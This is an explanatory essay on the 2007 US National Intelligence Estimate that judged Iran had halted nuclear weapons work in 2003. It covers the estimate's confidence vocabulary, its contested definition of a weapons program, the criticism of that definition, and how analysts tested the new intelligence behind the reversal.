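# The 2007 US Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Halted Nuclear Weapons Work

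## Iran's nuclear work and how US intelligence writes estimates

In November 2007, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They added that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, and that it was continuing the uranium enrichment it declared to international inspectors and described as civilian.

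The agencies delivered these conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of written judgment. On 3 December 2007 the government published the estimate's key judgments (the summary conclusions at the front) as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), but kept the body secret.

Few readers expected the estimate's opening sentence. In 2005 the same agencies had assessed, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and American diplomats had spent years using such assessments to persuade other governments to support sanctions. On 17 October 2007 President George W. Bush had mentioned World War III in connection with a nuclear Iran, as OODA Loop reported in *Iran New US Estimate Assesses Nuclear Capabilities* (2007). Bush later called the sentence "eye-popping", according to *CIA Support to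 Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study of the affair for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He was puzzled that Iran could have stopped its weapons program when it was testing missiles and had announced that it was enriching uranium again. Explaining how both could be true requires a description of what a nuclear weapon consists of.

### What a nuclear weapon requires

A usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and a means of delivery such as a missile. Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Iran was further along with uranium than with plutonium.

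Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at high speed. Each machine separates very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains.

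The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, and the two are closer than the percentages suggest. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with roughly 140 kilograms of other uranium. In reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, it is mixed with 19 kilograms, and in weapons-grade uranium enriched to 90 percent, with about a tenth of a kilogram. Ignoring losses, a plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 121 of the 140 kilograms. Inspectors can measure how far an operator has enriched uranium on a given day, but they cannot tell from the machines how far the operator intends to go.

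Weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a working weapon, requires different skills and workshops than producing the material. In an implosion device, a shell of high explosive around the nuclear core compresses it quickly and evenly until it can sustain a chain reaction. Builders must convert the enriched uranium to metal, cast and machine it into parts, develop the explosive system and a neutron source to start the reaction, and make the assembly fit a warhead. The Congressional Research Service notes that US officials and international inspectors believe Iran's earlier program aimed to develop an implosion weapon for the Shahab-3 ballistic missile.

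A state can do much of this work before it has any fissile material, so it can also stop the work while its centrifuges keep running. Stopping may not give the outside world much more time. Ten days after the estimate's release, Sharon Squassoni, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *Understanding the NIE* (2007) that proliferation analysts generally allow six months for weaponization once a state has its fissile material, and that producing the material is the bigger technical hurdle. US officials later estimated that Iran would need about a year for the same steps, because they believed it had gaps in its knowledge. On either figure, getting fissile material was the slowest necessary step in 2007, since the agencies thought Iran was very unlikely to have enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon before the end of 2009.

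### From Natanz to the Security Council, 2002 to 2006

As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A safeguards agreement in force since 1974 requires it to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In August 2002 a dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two sites that Iran had not disclosed, an enrichment facility at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Certain reactors use heavy water, and they can produce plutonium.

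Building nuclear facilities in secret was not in itself a breach, though many people thought it was. Under the rules then in force for Iran, it had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, and the safeguards agreement did not cover heavy water plants. Iran gave up the 180-day rule in February 2003, when the IAEA's Director General visited Natanz. He found a pilot plant with over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and next to it the shell of a commercial plant meant to hold more than 50,000.

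The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), issued in June, found that Iran had breached its reporting obligations. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them, and had processed some of this material at undeclared sites. The inspectors were also puzzled that Iran had turned part of the material into uranium metal, which neither its existing nor its planned reactors needed, and that 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride was missing. Iran said the missing material had escaped through leaking valves.

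On 12 September 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures. It also called on Iran to suspend enrichment and to sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. When inspectors had asked earlier that year to visit a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric and take swabs there, Iranian officials at first refused, arguing that only a state with an Additional Protocol in force had to allow it. They later gave way, and the samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. Iran said the particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had imported.

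Ten days before the deadline, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain went to Tehran. In a joint statement on 21 October 2003, reprinted in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, Iran agreed to cooperate fully with the IAEA, to sign the protocol and follow it before ratification, and to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). Iran called the suspension voluntary. The ministers recognized Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and offered the prospect of easier access to modern technology once they were satisfied about the program.

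Iran then admitted that the missing 1.9 kilograms had gone into centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric. It also admitted that it had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had separated a small amount of plutonium. The Director General set out these admissions on 10 November in another report to the Board, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). He described a policy of concealment that had lasted until the previous month, but reported "no evidence" to date that the undeclared work was part of a weapons program. The suspension took effect the same day, and Iran signed the protocol on 18 December.

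US intelligence would later date the end of the weapons program to these months. That halt was separate from the suspension of declared enrichment, which Iran announced and inspectors could check. Iran could hardly announce a halt in weapons work after telling the three ministers that its activities were "exclusively in the peaceful domain", so the agencies had to infer it from secret sources.

The public halt ended in January 2006, when Iran resumed enrichment. Iran also stopped observing the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified (Treverton dates the stop to October 2005, Squassoni to 2006). On 31 July 2006 the UN Security Council voted 14 to 1, with Qatar against, to make suspension mandatory, and gave Iran one month to comply. Iran's representative answered that the treaty recognized his country's right to enrich, and that the Council was acting only because Iran had ended a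 voluntary suspension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). Iran kept enriching, and the Council imposed sanctions in December. Diplomats in 2007 were therefore arguing over declared enrichment, which the agencies would leave out of their definition of a "nuclear weapons program".

### How the agencies write an estimate

An NIE usually begins with a request from a senior official or Congress, although the National Intelligence Council (NIC) sometimes starts one itself. The NIC is a group of senior analysts and outside experts who work under the Director of National Intelligence, the head of all the US intelligence agencies. One of its National Intelligence Officers, each of whom covers a region or subject, writes the terms of reference, which list the questions, divide up the drafting and set the schedule. The officer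 then sends the terms to the agencies for comment. The questions chosen at this stage determine what the estimate will be about, before anyone has weighed the intelligence reports.

One or more analysts, most often from the CIA, then write a draft. After the NIC criticizes it, representatives of the agencies meet to review the text line by line. This stage is called "coordination", a term Treverton suspects is partly a euphemism. The Iran estimate went through several rounds of coordination, each lasting several days. The representatives also work with their home agencies to assign a level of confidence to every key judgment, and they discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information. The National Clandestine Service, which runs the CIA's human spies, checks that the draft doesn't rely on any source that the agencies have recalled or seriously questioned.

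Finally, the text goes to the National Intelligence Board for approval. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Board, which includes the heads of the relevant agencies. Once the Board approves the text, officials brief it to the president. The whole process normally takes at least several months.

An agency that disagrees with the others can have its view recorded. In the 2007 key judgments, the State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran unlikely to be capable of producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2013, while the other agencies gave a range of 2010 to 2015. *Intelligence Estimates*, a study for members of Congress (Best, 2007), takes seriously the critics of this procedure within the profession. John McLaughlin, who had overseen the estimates as deputy head of the CIA, was among the officials skeptical of their value, and staff of the 9/11 Commission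 recorded the complaint that negotiation waters down the judgments. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials found that NIEs mostly compile conclusions from earlier papers by the same analysts. If that is right, an NIE shows what the agencies can jointly support, and reversing an earlier position, as the 2007 estimate did, requires overcoming a good deal of inertia.

### Likelihood and confidence

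The published key judgments open with a page on vocabulary, and most misreadings of the estimate come from skipping it. The agencies used two separate scales, one for likelihood (how probable it is that something is true or will happen) and one for confidence (how good the information behind the judgment is).

The analysts expressed likelihood with an ordered set of terms, from least to most likely: "remote", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "even chance", "probably" or "likely", "very likely", and "almost certainly". They attached no percentages. "Might" and "may" can mean that the analysts were unable to assess the likelihood. They used "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event whose consequences would be serious enough to mention.

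For confidence, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined three levels:

- High confidence generally means that a judgment rests on high-quality information, "and/or" that the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible. Such judgments are not certainties and can turn out to be mistaken.
- Moderate confidence applies where the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration that a higher level would need.
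- Low confidence generally means that the information is of questionable credibility or plausibility, that it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

A judgment can be highly likely or uncertain at any level of confidence. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Conversely, the agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material, meaning they thought this more likely than not but considered the evidence weak. Because the definition of high confidence uses "and/or", a judgment can reach the top level without excellent sources if the subject is tractable enough. Readers cannot tell from the label alone which of the two grounds the analysts had.

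### The Iraq estimate and the request from Congress

The agencies took this care because of their recent failure on Iraq. Their October 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became a central argument for the 2003 invasion, but the invading forces found no such weapons. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons. The Senate's intelligence committee accused the CIA's leaders of groupthink and of failing to tell policymakers how weak their information was. Squassoni attributes the error to analysts assuming Iraq's intentions and then interpreting its capabilities to match.

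Several changes followed, and the Iran estimate was their most prominent product at the time. The heads of the main collecting organizations, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, now had to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments. This addressed a fault of 2002, when agencies had weighed the sources differently. Every NIE would carry the explanation of likelihood and confidence, and drafters had to display disagreements, and the reasons for them, prominently in the key judgments. The Iran estimate also states at the outset that it does not assume Iran intends to acquire nuclear weapons. These changes could not supply information that the agencies had failed to collect, and the key judgments acknowledge gaps in the intelligence on Iran.

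The NIC decided to write the estimate in late 2006, partly because its existing assessment was aging while Iran's enrichment advanced. Congress also wanted an estimate, as some members feared that the administration was preparing for war. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, it required a comprehensive classified NIE on Iran, with an unclassified summary of the key judgments so far as the protection of sources allowed. According to Squassoni, the estimate was due by early 2007. To make the task manageable, the NIC agreed to produce three separate estimates on Iran instead of a comprehensive one. The nuclear estimate reached Congress on 1 December 2007, after the drafters had to reopen a nearly finished text because of new intelligence.

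## Defining a "nuclear weapons program"

The estimate sent to Congress was 140 pages long, with almost 1,500 source notes, according to NIC chairman Thomas Fingar (2008) in *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*. The public summary, released two days later, was two and a half pages long. It opens with the judgment that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", a phrase that has a footnote. By 2007 Iran had stopped some of the work needed to build a bomb but was continuing the rest, so whether the judgment is true depends on which work the agencies counted as part of the program.

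### The footnote and the scope note

The agencies defined Iran's "nuclear weapons program" as its weapon design and weaponization work and any covert work on uranium enrichment or conversion (the chemical processing that prepares uranium for the centrifuges). They excluded Iran's "declared civil work" on conversion and enrichment.

The estimate's definition counts weapon design work wherever it happens, but uranium work only if Iran hid it. It therefore excludes centrifuges under IAEA inspection at Natanz but includes identical machines in an undeclared workshop. Because the distinction depends on legal status, a plant's classification can change even if its equipment does not. Natanz went from a secret site to an inspected one within six months of its exposure in 2002. The agencies did not publish a list of the covert projects they meant, so outsiders cannot tell whether they counted the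 early work there as part of the program.

Secrecy mattered because the agencies assessed in key judgment F, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably make its bomb uranium at covert sites rather than declared ones. But what engineers learn at a declared plant is just as useful at a hidden one. When Representative John McHugh pressed Fingar on this in February 2008, Fingar conceded that going from reactor fuel to weapons grade was "not that much more demanding", according to testimony excerpted in Iran Watch's *House Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2008).

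In a scope note near the front of the document, the agencies explained why they drew the boundary so carefully. They assumed neither that Iran wanted nuclear weapons nor that it didn't, and meant to examine the intelligence for intent "or lack thereof".

The 2002 Iraq estimate had shown how assuming intent can mislead analysts. Fingar gave the example of ring magnets, which have many uses. Analysts who assumed Iraq had a centrifuge program saw its order for the magnets as evidence of one, but Iraq had wanted them for missiles.

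The same reasoning applies to Iranian enrichment. The machines can make either fuel or bomb material, so an analyst can classify them as weapons work only after deciding what they are for. If the agencies had included declared enrichment in the definition, they would have assumed an intent to build weapons, and readers could then have cited the enrichment as proof of that intent. This is a good argument for excluding declared enrichment, as the footnote does, but not for calling it "civil", which also assumes a purpose, in Iran's favor. The scope note more carefully describes a "dual-use uranium fuel cycle" and activities "at least partly civil in nature". The same wording in the footnote would have kept enrichment out of the definition without seeming to accept Iran's description of the plant.

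The agencies assumed that the strategic goals of Iran's leaders and the basic structure of its government would stay much as they had been since Ayatollah Khomeini died in 1989. They looked ten years ahead, a span they thought better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions, and used reporting available up to 31 October 2007. They also listed five questions, one about Iran's intentions, three about the factors and choices that might shape its decisions, and one about its capability. None is about whether weapons work was under way, although that is the subject of the first sentence.

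### The eight key judgments, sorted

The estimate letters its judgments A to H, often combining what Iran could do, what it was doing and what it wanted under one letter. The table separates these. Its last column lists statements about the options Iran was keeping open, or how it would act if it chose to build a weapon. The agencies' level of confidence follows each entry in brackets, or "none" if they gave no level.

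| | Capability | Activity | Intent | Option kept open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has no nuclear weapon now (moderate to high) | Military bodies worked on weapons until fall 2003 (high); halt in fall 2003 (high), lasting at least several years (high); no restart by mid-2007 (moderate) | Halted mainly in response to international scrutiny and pressure (high); less determined than the agencies had judged since 2005 (none); current intention unknown (none) | At a minimum, keeping the option open (moderate to high) |
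| B | Probably imported some weapons-usable material (low), but not enough for a weapon (moderate to high); has not produced enough itself (high) | – | – | Might buy a weapon or enough material abroad; the agencies "cannot rule out" this (none) |
| C | Enough highly enriched uranium by late 2009: possible but very unlikely (moderate); in 2010–2015: probable (moderate) | Declared enrichment resumed January 2006 (none); significant technical problems running the centrifuges (moderate) | – | – |
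| D | – | Research since fall 2003 with commercial and conventional military uses, some of limited use for nuclear weapons (high) | – | Developing skills, including enrichment, that it could apply to weapons (none) |
| E | – | – | Unclear whether Iran will maintain the halt or has set terms for a restart (none); leaders will be hard to dissuade from eventual development (moderate) | Only a political decision would plausibly keep Iran from a weapon, and Iran could reverse it (none) |
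| F | – | Covert conversion and enrichment probably halted, and probably not restarted by mid-2007 (none) | – | Would probably use covert sites to make weapons uranium (moderate) |
| G | Not enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015 (high) | – | – | – |
| H | Has the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to build weapons eventually (high) | – | – | – |

The agencies' high-confidence judgments are mostly about capability and activity, although the Energy Department and the NIC were less sure that the halt covered everything. The only high-confidence judgment about intent concerns why Iran had halted the work four years earlier. The agencies said they did not know Iran's current intentions, which were the subject of the first question in the scope note.

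The dates under C and G measure how soon Iran could have the material for one bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau kept its later uranium date, 2013, because it expected technical and management problems in the program, and every agency accepted that Iran might still lack the material after 2015. The plutonium route would take longer because Iran would have to finish a suitable reactor, run it, and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

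McHugh told Fingar that, according to press reports, Israel expected an Iranian weapon by 2009, and asked why the two countries' intelligence services disagreed. Fingar replied that they were only months apart. The Israelis regarded the threat as existential and planned for the worst case, while the Americans described the full range of dates and how likely they were. Both estimates included late 2009, which the Israelis used for planning and the Americans considered a remote possibility.

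### What changed between 2005 and 2007

The estimate's last page lists the agencies' new judgments beside those of May 2005. The agencies had judged in 2005 that Iran was "determined" to develop nuclear weapons, though not immovable. Beside that is their new judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work.

One entry is about intent and the other about activity, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. A government can remain determined to have a weapon and still stop work on it for some years. The agencies changed their minds about both. In 2005 they had high confidence that Iran was "determined" to have a weapon, but by 2007 they did not know whether it was. They also said a great deal about Iran's activity in 2007, having said little about it before. The 2005 text, as Treverton quotes it, concluded that Iran "seeks nuclear weapons", which covers both wanting a weapon and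 working on one. In 2007 the agencies separated the two meanings and gave a date on which the work had stopped.

The basis for the 2005 judgment is unclear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) infers that it drew on a review of old reporting and on the first few years of international investigation. In March 2005 a presidential commission had pointed to widespread gaps in intelligence on Iran. The Bulletin calls the 2005 findings tepid. That description fits the projected dates, in which the agencies had only moderate confidence, better than the firm statement about Iran's determination.

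The agencies' estimates of when Iran could make a weapon hardly changed between 2005 and 2007. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make one before the "early-to-mid next decade", but could have enough fissile material by the end of the decade if it progressed faster than it had so far. In 2007 the corresponding dates were 2010 to 2015 and, at the earliest, late 2009.

The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because the main 2005 date is for a finished weapon and the 2007 range is for enough uranium to make one. Adding the six months to a year that analysts allowed for weaponization changes the 2007 range from 2010–2015 to roughly mid-2010 to the end of 2016. The far end slips by about a year, well within the uncertainty of either forecast. Fingar said in his speech that the agencies had not changed their timelines for fissile material or a first explosive device. John Kringen,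 the CIA's director of intelligence, told the House committee that the timelines for a nuclear capability were "essentially unchanged".

The official announcement blurred this distinction. In the statement released with the key judgments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) said it was publishing them because "our understanding of Iran's capabilities has changed", although capability had changed the least.

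### One set of facts, two headlines

Two analysts could accept every judgment in the table and disagree only about the footnote. Both would agree that Iran stopped design and weaponization work in fall 2003 and had not resumed it by mid-2007, and that covert uranium work had probably stopped as well. They would also agree that Iran suspended declared enrichment in November 2003, restarted it in January 2006 and spent 2007 installing centrifuges at Natanz.

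An analyst who uses the footnote's definition would conclude that Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 and had not restarted it by mid-2007. An analyst who also counts declared enrichment would conclude that Iran suspended the program in late 2003, resumed part of it in January 2006 and was expanding it in 2007. They would disagree about whether Iran had an active nuclear weapons program even though they had seen the same reports.

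Until January 2006, the program would have counted as halted whether or not the definition included declared enrichment, because both enrichment and weapons work had stopped. Once Iran restarted its centrifuges, the headline finding of a halt depended on excluding declared enrichment. The agencies wrote the estimate almost two years after that restart.

The two analysts would also differ in confidence. Inspectors visited Natanz, so the second analyst can be surer than the first about what Iranian engineers were doing there, but less sure that the work was for weapons, because that depends on a judgment about the purpose of the enrichment. Nuclear warhead design has hardly any civilian explanation, so the first analyst can be confident of its purpose but can learn only from secret sources whether it has stopped.

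The choice of definition does not affect the estimate of when Iran could have enough uranium for a weapon, because that estimate must include the centrifuges at Natanz.

The officials responsible for the estimate did not keep to one definition. Ten weeks after its release, Fingar told the House committee that Iran's secret weapons program "has three components": fissile material, missiles and the weapons themselves. He said work on the first two continued, so by his description Iran had halted only one of the three. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, used a narrower description in Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell* (2009). He complained that journalists kept writing that the program had been cancelled, when the estimate had reported only a halt to "the design of an implosion warhead". The journalists' word "cancelled" did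 make the halt sound permanent, but McConnell's description doesn't match the text either. The key judgments never mention an implosion warhead, and the halt they describe includes covert conversion and enrichment.

### Was enrichment wrongly left out?

Critics focused on the production of fissile material, the slowest step in building a weapon. James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA and the Defense and Energy Departments, called it "the long pole in the tent" and said that the agencies had excluded the main cause of international alarm from their definition. The crucial decision, he wrote in a 2007 article quoted by The Washington Times (2015), was "hidden in a footnote". Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, in *Misreading the Iran Report*, objected that the footnote's complicated phrasing obscured the fact that only one aspect of the program had stopped, and not the most significant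 one. David Kay, who had led the search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Kay* that enriched uranium was "the real core" of a weapons program.

*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a Heritage Foundation paper by James Phillips (2008), gathered these complaints and added to them. Phillips wrote that Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges running and planned 54,000, yet had only one power reactor under construction, which Russia had agreed to fuel for its whole working life. He added that China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had all hidden weapons work behind civilian programs to some degree. Bomb designs dated from the 1940s, he argued, and Iran might have frozen its design work because it already had a usable design and wanted to master the harder step of enriching uranium first.

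The key judgments contradict part of this criticism. Four of the eight lettered judgments (B, C, F and G) are about obtaining fissile material, so the agencies did not ignore it. Phillips wrote that the key judgments contain no discussion of Iran's return to enrichment, but key judgment C gives the month in which it resumed. Squassoni made a similar charge and was half right, since the judgments mention the resumption but not Iran's abandonment of the Additional Protocol.

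Treverton's complaint is narrower and harder to answer. The agencies never stated in the key judgments that the accumulation of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. A specialist could compare the halt in Judgment A with the dates in Judgment C and see that the halt barely affected them, but a reader who didn't know that enrichment takes longer than weaponization couldn't work this out and would naturally assume that the halt meant a later bomb.

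Whether the halt delayed a bomb depended on how much weaponization work remained and when the uranium would be ready. In the Washington Institute's *How Much Does Weaponization Matter*, Patrick Clawson argued the day after the estimate's release that Iran had merely changed the order of its work, without slowing its progress "by a single day". Suppose that a year of weaponization work remained and that the uranium could not be ready before late 2009. Iran could then have waited until late 2008 to resume weaponization without delaying a bomb. If the uranium would not be ready until 2013, it could have waited until 2012.

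Representative Trent Franks put the single-day claim to Fingar, who did not endorse it because the agencies did not know how advanced the work had been when it stopped. But Fingar agreed that the timelines depended on fissile material and that Iran was working within "a cushion" in which the halt might not make much difference.

A 2007 analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment defended the definition on legal grounds. It argued that because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries make nuclear fuel, even when this brings them within months of a bomb, a "nuclear weapons program" under the existing rules requires proof of work on the weapon itself. The analysis accepted that there was a circumstantial case that Iran had begun enrichment with a weapons option in mind, but held that such a case did not belong in a one-sentence finding. The definition is a reasonable way to decide whether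 a state has broken the rules, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know how soon that state could have a bomb, because making the fuel is the slowest step and the treaty permits it.

### Missiles

The key judgments do not mention missiles. Phillips pointed to the Shahab-3, with a range of about 1,300 kilometers, and to a 3,000-kilometer missile bought from North Korea. He argued that such missiles are so inaccurate at those distances that paying for them makes little military sense unless they are meant to carry nuclear warheads. McConnell did not dispute the facts, and said in Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008) that Iran was still perfecting missiles that could reach North Africa and Europe.

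The missiles' poor accuracy doesn't establish that they belonged in the footnote. It bears on what Iran wants them for, and the agencies would have had to accept that argument about intent before counting the missiles as nuclear weapons work, just as with the centrifuges. The argument belonged more naturally among the estimate's judgments on intent, since the scope note put Iran's intentions first and the missiles were relevant evidence. Leaving the missiles out also limits what the estimate's dates mean. The dates cover only when Iran could have enough material for a single bomb, which is a earlier step than building a device that will "go bang underground", as Fingar put it, and a device small enough for a missile is harder to build than that.

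### The drafters' reasons

McConnell and Fingar gave similar explanations for the wording. They said they had written for readers who knew the subject, did not need to be told that enrichment was the bottleneck, and would first want to know what had changed. The heads of the agencies put the halt in the opening sentence because they thought it was the most important new judgment. Treverton notes that a June 2007 directive on analytic standards also required them to call attention to changed assessments.

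McConnell told the senators that the drafters had tried to prevent a misreading. They put the definition on the first page, "so everybody would see it", and used a semicolon to join the halt to the judgment that Iran was keeping its option open, so that nobody could quote a complete sentence about one without the other. Senator Christopher Bond thought that they had still stressed the wrong thing. He considered the main news to be the confirmation that Iran had run a weapons program, a finding that the drafters had put in a bullet point below the headline.

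These reasons explain the order and brevity of the text, but not why the agencies gave such a broad name to such a limited set of activities. "Weapon design and covert uranium work" would have described the same activities without a footnote. McConnell told the Senate committee that, with more time, he would have put a small diagram of the parts of a nuclear program at the front. A year later he said he would have begun with the three components (fissile material, warhead and delivery system) and reported that work on fissile material and delivery systems was continuing. Treverton would have settled for a warning in the scope note that the estimate's main finding was not about the enrichment for which the UN had imposed sanctions.

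## Testing the evidence that the work had stopped

The estimate came close to repeating the judgment of 2005. In early June 2007 the drafters gave Fingar a text that needed only the agency heads' approval. In a passage that Treverton quotes, Fingar recalls that its conclusions were essentially the old ones, put a little more clearly. Before the agency heads could consider it, new intelligence arrived that pointed to the opposite conclusion. The drafters reopened the text and spent much of the next five months checking whether the new intelligence was credible.

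### The June draft

Analysts wrote the June draft without going back to the original reports. Fingar told the investigative journalist Gareth Porter that earlier estimates "damn near came to be sacred texts", and that analysts did not reopen the information and judgments behind them. Robert Walpole, who had led a 2001 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, had pointed out to Fingar that nothing new was coming in on weaponization, although "we used to have a relatively large amount of stuff". The lack of new material could have suggested that the work had stopped, but only weakly. Porter thinks the older material Walpole meant was a batch of documents that reached the CIA in 2004, and the source may just have had no more to give. The draft kept to the 2005 view.

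Fingar says a years-long collection effort began to produce "significant new streams of information" in the first half of 2007. At first nobody had cross-checked the information or knew whether it was reliable, so the agencies did not yet change their public statements. In early July Fingar repeated the 2005 estimate's words to the House Armed Services Committee, saying that Tehran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* reports that during a break in one of the committee's hearings that summer, the CIA's top analyst indicated to a reporter that new intelligence was partly why the estimate was delayed.

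Members of Congress who had asked for the estimate were unhappy about another delay. Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the National Intelligence Officer in charge of the draft, met several of them over the following weeks, some more than once. Fingar told Porter it was the third serious delay, and he feared that missing another date would look like a cover-up for an administration bent on war.

### What the press reported about the new material

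Officials confirmed very little on the record. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, said on the day of the release that the reversal rested "on new intelligence, some of which has been received in the last few months", according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007). All the more specific details came from unnamed sources in newspaper reports, and the government has not published the intelligence.

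The best-known evidence is an intercepted conversation. Linzer and Warrick (2007), in the Washington Post report *US Finds That Iran Halted Nuclear Arms Bid in 2003*, cited a source familiar with the intelligence who said that a senior Iranian military official had complained that the nuclear program had been "shuttered years earlier". A former US official gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, but in that account the speaker was a senior government official who complained that the program "was suspended". The two newspapers were probably describing the same call. Neither printed the Iranian's own words, and the difference between their paraphrases matters because "shuttered" sounds more final than "suspended". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Michael Goodman and Wyn Bowen thought that "suspension" might have suited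 the estimate's findings better than "halt".

Porter cites two further details from the press. The Los Angeles Times reported that some of the information came from the "journal or diary" of an Iranian involved in managing the military program. The Washington Post reported that the intercepted snippets involved an officer whose name also appeared in the 2004 documents, which had supposedly come from a laptop taken out of Iran's covert program. Neither detail has official confirmation. Goodman and Bowen list other reports from the weeks after the release, including reports of defectors, a CIA scheme to persuade Iranian officials to change sides, satellite surveillance and radiation monitoring, and they call all of these speculation.

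A senior intelligence official warned the Los Angeles Times against looking for a single "Rosetta stone". Officials pointed instead to several developments, including Iran's decision to let foreign journalists visit Natanz. That visit is nearly worthless as evidence about warhead work, since Natanz was a declared plant that inspectors already visited. But it is plausible that the agencies relied on more than one piece of evidence. Goodman and Bowen reason that the agencies would not have reversed themselves, with no dissent on the halt itself, on the word of one or two sources, and that they probably had several of different types. They infer this from how carefully the agencies were likely to behave after Iraq, which doesn't show what the sources were.

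Some people outside the government had already guessed that the work had stopped. In Arms Control Wonk's *IC* (2007), a blog post written on the day of the release, the author recalled arguing in July 2005, two years before the intercepts, that a bureaucratic reorganization in Iran in late 2003 might have stopped the secret program. He got the idea from a published speech by Hassan Rouhani about how Iran made its nuclear decisions, and he called the argument an educated guess.

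### Checking the material

Treverton describes a "zero-based" review, in which the team did not start from its old conclusions. The analysts assessed the new reports in light of the old ones, then reread the earlier reporting with the new information in mind. Rereading mattered because the same facts can support different explanations. An analyst who believes the weaponization work is continuing may see a gap in reporting on it as a failure to collect intelligence, while one who has just read that the work stopped may see the gap as a result of the halt.

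The agencies that collected the intelligence also had to submit the source reviews required by the post-Iraq rules. For an intercepted call, such a review can establish who was speaking, on what line, and whether the translation is sound, but not whether the speaker was well informed.

An intercept also cannot rule out that the speaker was performing. Senior officials began to hear about the intercepts in July, according to Linzer and Warrick, and several of the president's top advisers suggested that the intercepts were part of a clever Iranian deception. Intelligence officers then examined that possibility, for months according to the Post and for several weeks according to what Fingar told Porter. In "Red Team" exercises, groups of officers tried to find flaws in the new evidence.

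The suspicion of deception was reasonable because Iran had a long record of concealment and stood to gain if Washington believed the weapons work was over. If Iranian commanders knew or guessed that the Americans were listening, they could easily have spread that story by staging a few conversations in which they complained about the halt.

But the story would also have been awkward for Iran to plant. An officer who complains that his weapons program has been closed is admitting that there was one, which Iran had always denied. *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (Iran Watch, 2007) records that on 9 December, after the estimate came out, the Foreign Ministry again rejected the claim that Iran had run a weapons program until 2003. A private admission that the government can disown does less damage than a public one, so this argument makes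 deception less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the analysts had a diary, a halt would have been even harder to fake, because the forgers would have had to keep two kinds of source consistent with each other and with everything the agencies already knew.

The published accounts do not explain which arguments persuaded the analysts, but they report that the estimate had an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the new information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities. The annex remains secret, so outsiders do not know which alternatives the analysts considered in it or how seriously. Readers with clearance could at least see what else the evidence might show, which readers of the 2002 Iraq estimate had been less able to do.

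Two more reviews came from inside the agencies. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Treverton that he had kept Fingar and Van Diepen in his office for several afternoons, demanding that they "Prove it!", and that they did. Before the agency heads met on 27 November, Fingar also asked his Analytic Integrity and Standards Staff to review the draft independently. The staff worked for Fingar, who was responsible for the estimate, so the review was more independent of the drafters than of him. Such a review is good at finding claims that lack a source or conclusions that go beyond their evidence, but it does not add new evidence.

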